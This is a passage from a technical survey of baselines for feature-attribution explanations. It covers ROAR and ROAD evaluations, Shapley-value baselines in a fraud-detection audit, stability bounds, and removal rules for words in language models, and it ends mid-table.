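Results from Hooker and colleagues strongly support retraining. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining reduced the drop from 76 percentage points to about 13, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

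They also tested a case with a known answer, in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't drop until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

On three image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, clearly did better than random.

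The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one we want to explain. If features a and b always have the same value and the original model reads only a, a faithful explanation attributes the model's predictions to a. But when we remove a and retrain, the new model can use b instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation gets no credit. An explanation that attributes the predictions to b gets the same result. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy of the information disappears. That would show that a and b are redundant, but not which one the original model uses. ROAR is therefore closer to being true to the data than true to the model. Fine-tuning the original model to accept masked inputs, and then explaining the fine-tuned model, would at least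 mean that the test and the explanation use the same model.

ROAR can also give a good explanation a bad score because the holes left by removed pixels reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task where a model classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR removes it. But the retrained model can still get the right answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy doesn't drop.

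They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the class information available to the retrained model. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the test fills every hole with the same colour, the mask is plainly visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all the information the mask gives about the class counts towards the result.

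The effect can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

### Making the holes hard to see

Rong and colleagues propose filling in removed pixels so that a network can't easily tell which ones were removed. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those beside, above or below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging. These filled-in pixels were much harder for networks to detect than pixels set to a fixed colour.

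With this filling, the rankings of eight attribution methods were much more similar whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. The rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from about 0 to 0.61 with retraining and to 0.58 without it, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Retraining also made much less difference with the new filling. With a fixed colour, the rankings of methods with and without retraining had correlations of only 0.15 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.09 when the least important were. With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

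ROAD has a practical advantage and applies to the original model. But a correlation of 0.6 leaves considerable disagreement between the two tests, though Rong and colleagues note that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones. A larger problem is that agreement wouldn't make either test valid, since both may share a bias. Averaging over neighbours also restores smooth regions such as sky almost perfectly, so it has a milder form of the image generator's problem.

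Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD seem to share. They blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Smoothing the maps by replacing each attribution score with the highest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76.

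They believe the tests favour maps that remove connected blocks of pixels. To show this, they removed pixels from photographs of birds without using any explanation. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed a random half of the pixels and 28% when they removed a random rectangle covering half the image. The scattered pixels that remain in the first case still show most of the bird, while a rectangle can hide it.

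The rectangles seem to be better evidence of bias than the blurred maps. Blurring can make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out errors, even though it adds no information, so some of the improvement may be real. A random rectangle contains no information about the model, yet it still scores much better than random pixels.

Song and colleagues also construct a small example in which the less informative explanation gets the better ROAR score. An input has two independent yes-or-no features, and the label always equals the first. Some models rely on feature 1, and others, which are bad models, rely on feature 2. A faithful explanation identifies the feature each model relies on. An explanation that always selects feature 1 can't show which model is being explained, but it scores better because removing feature 1 always removes the information about the label.

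### Subtracting one curve from another

Blücher and colleagues keep the original model and try to cancel the effect of the baseline. They first measured how well different ways of filling in randomly removed patches of an image preserved the network's prediction. The choice of filling had the largest effect, more than twice that of the number of patches and about five times that of their shape. Two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture responded very differently to patches of the mean colour, because the more elaborate training of one had made it insensitive to plain patches.

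These random removals show how far the output falls for reasons unrelated to any explanation. Blücher and colleagues therefore run the test in both directions and subtract:

symmetric relevance gain = area with the least important features removed first − area with the most important removed first

A higher value is better. A baseline that makes the output collapse after any removal lowers both areas, so much of the effect cancels out. A random ranking has an expected value of zero with any baseline. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings of attribution methods across 40 ways of removing parts of an image.

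Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, and found that the combined score was as unstable as the deletion and insertion scores. They think Blücher and colleagues got consistent results because their baselines left a lot of the information in the image.

The linear example supports the sceptical view. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), take an explanation that ranks feature 2 as more important. With a zero baseline, the outputs add up to 5 + 0 when feature 1 is removed first and 3 + 0 when feature 2 is removed first, so the combined score is 2. With the baseline (0, 4), the sums are 5 + 4 and 7 + 4, so the combined score is −2. Subtraction cancels any effect that is the same for every order of removal, but the disagreement about which feature matters more remains because it comes from comparing the input with different baselines.

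### Tasks with a known answer

A different approach is to build a task in which we know which features matter and check whether the explanations find them. The test then needs no baseline because we know the answer from how we built the task. Hooker and colleagues did this with a 16-feature dataset, and Frye and colleagues did it with an outlier detector and five altered features. For text, we can use a formal language, since its rules determine exactly which symbols make a string valid.

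Knowing the correct answer can also reveal a faulty test. Hooker and colleagues could see ROAR's advantage over the ordinary deletion test on the 16 features because they knew the ranking was the worst possible. On ImageNet, nobody could have told whether a sharp drop in accuracy was due to a good explanation or a faulty test.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use a dataset of artificial birds whose individual parts they can remove. Removing a part leaves a picture of a bird without it, which is much closer to real absence than a grey patch. They can then compare the effect of removing a part with the importance an explanation gives it. This is still a removal test, and a bird without a part is a normal input only if the model has seen such birds in training.

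Known answers describe the task, but a model may solve the task in a way its designers didn't intend. An explanation that faithfully reports what the model does would then fail the test. High accuracy reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because models A and C are both perfect on a task where a and b are always equal. The features therefore have to vary independently enough that only a model using the right ones can succeed, or the researchers have to check separately what the model uses, as Sturmfels and colleagues did with the bright patch in their handwritten digits.

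Even someone who knows the model completely can't always tell how large each score should be, as the linear examples show. Known-answer tasks work best when the answer is a list of relevant features, because an explanation that ranks an irrelevant feature first is then wrong under any baseline. These tasks are usually much simpler than real ones, so a baseline that works on 16 numbers or artificial birds may fail on photographs or English sentences, where the model has learned many more ways to respond to a strange input.

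## How far do attributions move when only the baseline changes?

An explanation's dependence on its baseline is easier to measure than its faithfulness. We keep the model, the input and the summary rule the same, compute the scores with each of two baselines, and compare the results.

For a linear model, replacing the baseline x′ with x″ changes the score of feature i by exactly wᵢ(x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ), whatever the input is. In the lender's model, moving from the zero baseline to the average applicant, (5, 4), lowers everyone's score for the job by 10 and for years as a customer by 12.

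The effect depends on the applicant. For someone at (10, 10), the scores fall from 20 and 30 to 10 and 18, so both features still raise the prediction and their order stays the same. For someone at (3, 2), the scores fall from 6 and 6 to −4 and −6, so both signs flip. The sign flips for any value between the two baselines. In a column of positive numbers such as income, switching from zero to the mean therefore reverses the sign for everyone below the average.

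Sarpong and Commey credit Sturmfels and colleagues with showing that Integrated Gradients can give most features attributions of the opposite sign when the baseline changes from zero to the mean. Since using a different baseline means asking a different question, they consider this a failure only when researchers don't report which baseline they used or present the scores as the only correct ones.

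### Six baselines on tabular data

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran an early comparison of baselines on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features, covering body movements, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and reoffending by criminal defendants. They explained a small neural network with Integrated Gradients and two related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, and a support vector machine with KernelSHAP.

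They tried six baselines with each method:

- a constant, such as zero
- a random sample of training rows, which they call the expectation baseline
- a blurred copy of the input
- the input with Gaussian noise added
- uniform noise over each feature's range
- the input farthest from the one being explained

Blurring mixes each feature's value with those of its neighbours, but the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. Haug and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns 1,000 times and averaged the results. The blurred baseline then performed almost exactly as well as the constant one, probably because blurring evens out the differences between features.

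To judge the scores, Haug and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. A steep drop means the scores had picked out features the model needs. They call this discriminative power. They describe the effect of the baseline as potentially dramatic, but they show it as curves and give no summary figure for its size.

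The constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines generally did well, but none was best everywhere. Uniform noise and the farthest input often had trouble beating a random ranking. On the card fraud data, where 99.8% of rows belonged to one class, all the baselines did equally well.

Uniform noise was among the better baselines for photographs in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues. Haug and colleagues suggest that it fails on tabular data because it produces values unlike the real data, and that scores improve as the baseline gets closer to the data distribution. The expectation baseline fits this account. The constant baseline also fits if the constant was zero, because Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, which made their mean zero.

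The Gaussian baseline fits less well because its noise is centred on the input and not on the data. In a linear model, adding noise εᵢ to feature i gives the score

wᵢ (xᵢ − (xᵢ + εᵢ)) = −wᵢεᵢ

The input's own value cancels out, leaving only the weight and the noise. Such scores explain very little about a single prediction, but they can still do well on a test that measures accuracy over a whole dataset, because features with large weights will often rank near the top. The ordering of the six baselines is tentative because the test also fills removed features with noise, and the choice of filling can change which method scores best.

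### Different maps with the same test score

Two baselines can do equally well on a faithfulness test and still give very different explanations. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) shows this for neural operators, which are networks that predict the solution of a physical equation over a grid. One of them takes the permeability of a porous material at each point and predicts how fluid flows through the material. The input is a grid of numbers, like an image, and the explanation is a heat map.

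The paper compares a zero baseline with the mean of each sample. The choice barely affected the faithfulness scores, but the two heat maps for the same permeability grid differed greatly. This is possible because each baseline had its own explainer and its own reference values to match. Hwang and colleagues make the same point about background data for SHAP, where each background distribution defines a different set of true Shapley values. An explainer can estimate either set accurately even if the two sets are very different.

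For permeability, the mean is a better baseline than zero because zero isn't an admissible value in the equation. For other quantities, the choice hardly matters. Heat fields average close to zero, so the two baselines are nearly the same. *OperatorSHAP* recommends always reporting the baseline with the heat map.

A baseline that works well on simple images may also do worse on complex ones. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) explain why an image classifier is uncertain. Their baseline is a realistic image that resembles the input and belongs to the same predicted class, but about which the classifier is almost certain, so the scores add up to nearly all of the classifier's uncertainty about the input. When they used this baseline in ordinary Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path from baseline to input,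 it did relatively well on simple greyscale images and worse on colour photographs of faces. Their full method uses an image generator to keep the path realistic too.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

The largest comparison on tabular data is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the April 2026 audit by Inês Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They computed Shapley values with eight baselines for logistic regression and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Four of the five datasets are public and cover maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. The fifth comes from a real card-fraud detection system and has 54 features.

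Five of the eight baselines are familiar: zero, the mean, marginal, product-of-marginals and conditional. The uniform baseline draws each value from a fixed range. The counterfactual baseline uses versions of the input altered so that the model reaches a different outcome. The filtered conditional baseline uses only data rows whose predictions fall within a chosen range, for example to compare a risky applicant with safe ones.

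Software for different kinds of Shapley value often uses different approximations, which makes the results hard to compare. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided this by training the same kind of neural network to predict the scores for each baseline. They compared each network's output with a slower KernelSHAP calculation that used the same baseline.

On average, these networks found the correct top feature in 90% of cases with the zero baseline, but in only 63% with the conditional baseline and 53% with the counterfactual one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the differences between the eight come from the baselines and not from approximation errors. That seems too confident for the conditional and counterfactual baselines, because people who saw conditional explanations saw the wrong top feature more than a third of the time.

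Agreement between baselines was measured by the rank correlation between their Shapley values. The marginal and product-of-marginals rankings agreed. This was partly expected, because the two baselines give identical scores in any linear model, and logistic regression is linear in log odds. The zero baseline's rankings did not agree with those from the baselines drawn from data. Conditional scores also differed from the marginal ones and spread credit over more features.

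The table shows two of their faithfulness tests together with the ratings that people gave the explanations.

| Baseline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
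| Product-of-marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to cases that people reviewed without any explanation.

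### Did the deletion test favour the zero baseline?

The deletion test in the audit tracks entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, instead of the prediction. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives each class a probability of one half. After each removal, the test calculates the share of the total rise in entropy that has occurred so far. The score is 1 minus the average share.

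Suppose a model has two features, and the entropy is 0.2 for the full input and 0.7 with both features removed. If removing the top-ranked feature raises the entropy to 0.6, the shares are 0.8 and 1, so the score is 0.1. If the entropy rises only to 0.3, the shares are 0.2 and 1, so the score is 0.4.

Entropy does not capture the direction of a change. A probability of 0.9 has the same entropy as a probability of 0.1, so if removing one feature takes the model from one to the other, the test records no effect.

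The zero baseline scored best of the eight, at 0.11. If the test also filled removed features with zeros, this result is close to circular, as it would be for a linear model. Tracking entropy reduces the zero baseline's advantage but probably doesn't remove it.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* doesn't specify what replaces the removed features. It cites Perez and colleagues for the test, but they blurred image pixels, and blurring has no obvious equivalent for tabular data. Other work commonly fills with zeros. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods on networks built so that the correct attributions are known, describes replacing pixels with black as standard practice.

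The mean baseline came second to last, with 0.19. A test that filled in means should have favoured it, so this result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the test used zeros. The differences are also small compared with the noise. All eight scores lie between 0.11 and 0.20, and their standard deviations range from 0.08 to 0.24. The deletion result is therefore weak evidence that zero-baseline explanations are more faithful.

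### How people responded to the explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Reviewers saw the model's risk score and the four features with the largest Shapley values, along with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The layout was always the same and the baseline varied at random, with some cases showing no explanation.

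People found zero-baseline explanations the least clear (odds ratio 0.57) and product-of-marginals explanations the clearest (1.52). If people called the average explanation clear 70% of the time, for example, these ratios would correspond to about 57% and 78%. A typical review also took about 16% longer with a zero-baseline explanation than with no explanation.

How the data were coded may explain some of the confusion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left the numerical features in their original units, so the zero baseline compares a pregnant woman's clinical measurements with measurements of zero. An ordinary value can then get a large score only because it is far from zero.

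They suggest that product-of-marginals explanations were clear because this baseline is true to the model, which may be easier to follow than conditional logic. The rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. The zero baseline is equally true to the model, in that unused features get no credit, yet it came last. The marginal baseline shares this property, but its rating of 1.18 was no higher than the conditional baseline's 1.23. The gap between 1.18 and the product of marginals' 1.52 may also be partly chance, since the standard errors are 0.14 and 0.19.

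Explanations could make people more confident without improving their decisions. Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but barely changed the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 0.99). Counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations had similar effects. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies.

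None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but the study could not rule out a moderate effect. With a standard error of 0.19, the 95% interval for conditional explanations is roughly 0.7 to 1.4. The model's own error was by far the strongest predictor of whether people got a case wrong, so the explanations did little to help them notice its mistakes.

The standard tests didn't predict these reactions either. The filtered conditional baseline had the best insertion score and concentrated credit on the fewest features, which many researchers assume makes an explanation easier to read, but people rated it the second most confusing. Across individual cases, people tended to report lower confidence when the explanation was more concentrated. These ratings measure only plausibility, but they show that a baseline chosen for its test scores may confuse the people who use it.

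### When the input changes slightly

Two applicants who differ only by a month in age should normally get almost the same explanation. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far removal-based scores can move when the input changes, and that limit depends on the baseline.

Let L be the maximum rate of change of the model's output, so the outputs for two inputs a distance t apart differ by at most L × t. With a fixed or marginal baseline, the same limit applies to v(S) for every set S. The replacement values don't depend on the kept values, so filling in the removed features never moves two inputs further apart.

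With the conditional baseline, a change in the kept values also changes the replacements. If we keep a person's age and remove her income, an extra year of age means drawing from the incomes of a slightly different group. The limit on the rate of change rises to

L + 2BM

As before, B is the limit on the size of the model's output. M is the fastest rate at which the distribution of replacement values can change with the kept values. If the features are independent, M is zero and all three baselines have the same limit.

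In the model f = x₁ + x₂, conditional values can change more than marginal ones. Suppose both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. If we keep only x₁ and raise it by 1, the marginal v({1}) rises by 1, but the conditional v({1}) rises by 1 + ρ because the expected value of x₂ also changes. The steepest slope of f in any direction is √2, so the conditional value changes faster than the model itself when ρ is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

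For two such features with a positive correlation, the formula that Lin and colleagues give for normal distributions becomes

M = ½ √(2ρ / (1 − ρ²))

For a classifier, B is 1, so the conditional baseline adds about 1.2 to the limit at a correlation of 0.5, about 3.1 at 0.9, and about 10 at 0.99. For Shapley values, the greatest possible distance between the two lists of scores is the limit for v multiplied by 2√d and by the distance between the inputs. Ablation scores have the same multiplier, so switching between Shapley values and ablation scores doesn't change the guarantee.

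These are worst-case limits, and actual changes are usually smaller. In simulations with a logistic regression, the largest changes stayed within the limits and were greater with the conditional baseline than with the other two. When two of the features were identical, the conditional limit was infinite, but the scores changed by a finite amount.

Lowering L during training can also make explanations more stable. Lin and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the quality of white wines from 11 features, using different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. More weight decay made the Shapley values change less with all three baselines. They found the same for handwritten digits, whether they replaced removed patches with zeros or the average image.

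The audit's stability results match this theory only in part. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ranked the eight baselines by how much the scores changed under small changes to the input, relative to the change in the model's output. A lower average rank means greater stability. The conditional baseline averaged 4.7 and the marginal one 3.7, as the theory would suggest. But the mean baseline, which has the same theoretical limit as the marginal one, was less stable than both, at 5.2. One reason may be that half of their models were LightGBM, whose output jumps wherever a tree splits. L is then infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Averaging over many background rows may soften these jumps, but the mean baseline uses only a single replacement input.

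### When the model changes slightly

When the model changes and the input stays the same, the conditional baseline gives the stronger guarantee on how much attribution scores can change. Lin and colleagues prove that the scores of two models can differ by at most 2√d times the largest gap between the models' outputs. That gap is measured over all possible inputs for a fixed or marginal baseline, but only over inputs that occur in real data for the conditional baseline.

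Models A and B never differ on real data but differ by 20 on the impossible input (0, 1). The limit is therefore 0 for the conditional baseline and 2√2 × 20, or about 57, for the other two. The actual distance between the two models' marginal scores, (5, 0) and (0, 5), is about 7, so the limit is very loose in this case.

A company that compresses a model to make it cheaper to run may check that the new version gives nearly the same outputs on real data. Passing this check guarantees that conditional scores stay similar. To guarantee the same for marginal scores, the company would also have to compare the two versions on combinations of feature values that never occur.

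Lin and colleagues compared baselines using two logistic regressions on four simulated features, the first two of which were identical. One model gave these two features weights of 5 and 0, and the other 0 and 5. Because the features were identical, the models always made the same predictions. Their conditional Shapley values were almost the same, but their zero-baseline and marginal values could differ widely. When they lowered the correlation between the two features, the models began to disagree on realistic inputs and the advantage of the conditional baseline shrank.

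Replacement values outside the data distribution can also let a model hide its reliance on a feature.

The conditional guarantee assumes that we know the conditional distribution exactly, so it no longer holds if an estimator sometimes fills in impossible values.

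## What can stand in for a missing word?

We can delete a word from a sentence without putting anything in its place, whereas a row in a table has to keep all its columns. But the shorter sentence may mean something else, as "The film was not good" does without "not". Most alternatives to deletion keep the word's position in the sentence and fill it with something else.

### What the model receives

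A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer then updates each token with a weighted average of information from the other tokens. These weights are the model's attention. We can remove a word at any of these stages.

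| How we remove "not" | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Five positions, with zeros in place of the embedding of "not" |
| Padding token | Five tokens, the fourth being padding |
| Mask token | Five tokens, the fourth being a symbol for a hidden word |
| Unknown-word token | Five tokens, the fourth being a symbol for text outside the vocabulary |
| Deletion | Four tokens, with "good" now in fourth place |
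| Attention mask | Five tokens, but the others give no attention to "not" |
| Language model | Several full sentences, such as "The film was very good", whose outputs we average |

In models such as BERT, a widely used transformer, the classifier still receives nonzero values for a word whose embedding is set to zero, because the model adds information about position to each embedding.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes how the attention mask works. Suppose "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.4 and "film" a weight of 0.3. Hiding "not" sets its weight to zero and divides the remaining weights by 0.6, so they add to 1 again and "film" gets 0.5. The classifier then uses the same four words as after deletion, but "good" is still in the fifth position.

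A mask token indicates that a word is missing, which could be "very" or "not", whereas deletion leaves no sign of a gap. Deleting "not" therefore compares the review with a version that has no negation, while masking it compares the review with a version in which one word is illegible. The two methods can give different scores even if the model handles both inputs well. Deletion is especially awkward for a grammar classifier, because removing a word may create the kind of error the classifier is meant to detect.

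What counts as a word also matters. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, give the example of "unmotivated", which the language model RoBERTa splits into three tokens. If one of them is "un", removing it alone leaves "motivated". Aghababaei and colleagues use Integrated Gradients and add up the scores of a word's tokens. With a removal-based method, it is safer to remove all of a word's tokens together.

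### Training decides which replacement is neutral

BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Mask tokens replaced most of the hidden words, so they are a familiar input for these models. GPT-2 and Gemma instead learned to predict each token from the ones before it. Such models usually have no mask token, and if we add one, its embedding means nothing without further training.

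Even a masked language model may be poorly suited to masked inputs once it has become a classifier. Developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples, which rarely contain masks. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model fine-tuned to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking "superb" to explain its rating leaves only a mask token, as masking any other word would. The labelled examples included no such input, so the model's output depends largely on its earlier training and on chance, such as the random numbers used to start the fine-tuning.

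Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token alone 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8. The ablation score of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.15 in the second.

Hase and colleagues use this example to restate the problem with out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that for a given trained model, we know why the output changed, because replacing the word was the only change we made. However, people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but part of it reflects the model's state before training. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", borrowing the term from Jacovi and Goldberg. One can check for this by training the model several times and comparing the scores, though the scores may also differ because the runs learned different things.

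### Five removal rules compared

Hase and colleagues tested which rules produce the least unusual inputs by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy the classifiers lost. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

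They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of five ways: hiding them with the attention mask, replacing them with the mask token, deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, or replacing them with words proposed by a language model. They removed the same tokens each way, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unusual the resulting inputs were.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. The table shows the largest lead that the better of the two had over the third-best rule, in percentage points of accuracy.

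| | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

The zero embedding scored up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Words proposed by a language model regularly scored more than 10 points below the best rule. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for classifiers trained in the usual way. When they also trained the classifiers on texts with missing words, the differences between the rules almost disappeared.

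The poor result for the language model's words is harder to interpret than the others. If "film" is the only word left of a bad review, a language model may well complete it as praise. The classifier then correctly labels this ordinary English as positive, but that counts as an error because the original review was negative. Accuracy can therefore fall even when the input isn't unusual. The other four rules add no new words, so they are easier to compare with each other.

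The comparison also covers only masked language models, for which one would expect the mask token to do well.

### Mask, padding or zero as the baseline for Integrated Gradients

Following these results, Hase and colleagues used a row of mask tokens as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but for a different reason. They want the model's output on the baseline to be close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the whole prediction. They ran a model on inputs made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens:

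| Model's output on | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

For a single token, the outputs on mask tokens and on padding hardly differ. With 25 or more tokens, the output is close to zero on mask tokens but not on padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed the padding embedding, whereas the model learned to treat the mask token as a stand-in for any word. This is only a guess, and software normally uses the attention mask to hide padding from the model, which limits what the model can learn about it. They don't say which model produced the outputs, so it is unclear how widely the pattern holds.

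Sinha Roy and Kundu's attribution method did better than an earlier one with a padding baseline in nearly all their tests, but the baseline wasn't the only difference. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from a baseline embedding to a word's embedding, and most points on that path don't correspond to any word. Both methods therefore follow a path through real words instead, and Sinha Roy and Kundu also changed how those words are chosen. The better scores could come from the new path, the new baseline or both.

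Aghababaei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token. They explained BERTAgent, a model based on RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, a focus on setting and achieving goals. They compared four baselines: zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average of RoBERTa's input embeddings. On four collections of tweets, film reviews and personal stories, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depended only weakly on the baseline. The mask token was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equally good.

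They also looked at the output on the baseline itself. For most text lengths, the zero baseline gave the output closest to zero. The mask token's output was fairly constant across lengths, but always further from zero than the zero baseline's.

The two studies disagree about whether a row of mask tokens is neutral, probably because they used different models. A classifier's output on such a row depends on how it was fine-tuned and may not be near zero. Anyone using Integrated Gradients can check for this by running their own model on each candidate baseline, at the lengths of the texts they want to explain.

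The weak dependence that Aghababaei and colleagues found is also not very reassuring, because explanations of the same input can differ even when test results are similar, as with the heat maps in *OperatorSHAP*. Checking that the scores add up correctly doesn't help either, since the mask token had the smallest error on that check and still did worst on faithfulness.

### Averaging over plausible words

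Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, replace a word with many alternatives instead of a special symbol. They hide the word, ask BERT how likely each possible word is in that place, and average the classifier's outputs with these probabilities as weights:

output without word i = Σ P(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place i), summed over all words w

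This is the conditional baseline applied to text. The main argument for it is that every input the classifier sees reads like normal language.

Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The film was … good" with "very" 50% of the time, "quite" 30% of the time and "not" 20% of the time, and the classifier returns 0.95, 0.85 and 0.1 for the three sentences. The weighted average is 0.475 + 0.255 + 0.02 = 0.75. The original review, "The film was not good", scores 0.1, so the ablation score of "not" is 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65. If the classifier returns 0.9 for "The film was good", deleting "not" gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The averaged score is closer to zero because BERT sometimes puts "not" back.

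This becomes a serious problem when the other words make the missing one easy to predict. In "The film was … good at all", almost no word except "not" fits. Suppose BERT gives "not" a probability of 95% and "very" 5%, and the classifier returns 0.05 with "not" and 0.85 with "very". The average is then 0.09, so the score of "not" is only 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, even though replacing "not" with "very" would turn a firm rejection into praise.

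In general, let p be the probability that BERT gives to the original word. The original word then contributes p × f(x) to the average, and the ablation score is

(1 − p) × [ f(x) − average output with the other candidate words ]

If the classifier outputs a probability, the size of a word's score cannot exceed 1 − p, where p is the probability BERT gives that word. A word that BERT predicts with 99% confidence can score at most 0.01, however strongly the classifier relies on it.

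Pham and colleagues (2022) make this criticism in *Double Trouble*. They also point out that the deletion test Kim and colleagues used to judge their method was circular, because it also filled the gaps with BERT's words. In their own experiments, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging over BERT's words was better than ordinary leave-one-out scores.

The near-zero score is true to the data, because the rest of the sentence already implies "not". Finding out whether the classifier uses "not" or relies only on "at all" would require masking or deleting "not", which makes the sentence less natural.

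Averaging is also slow. Hase and colleagues found it more than ten times slower than the other rules, even with only 10 samples per input. If several words are missing, the words sampled to replace them must also fit together. Sampling each word separately could produce "The film were terrible", much as the product-of-marginals baseline combines one person's height with another's weight.

### Models that predict the next word

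*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measures how unusual different replacements are for a next-word model. It uses two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model: one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow instructions in general.

A next-word model gives every text a probability, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used to test whether replacing tokens made a text out-of-distribution for the model. They replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had ranked highest. They counted the altered text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of 200 original texts from the same dataset. The table shows the percentage of altered SST-2 sentences that were out-of-distribution for the instruction-trained version, with one column for each attribution method used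 to choose the tokens.

| Replacement | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
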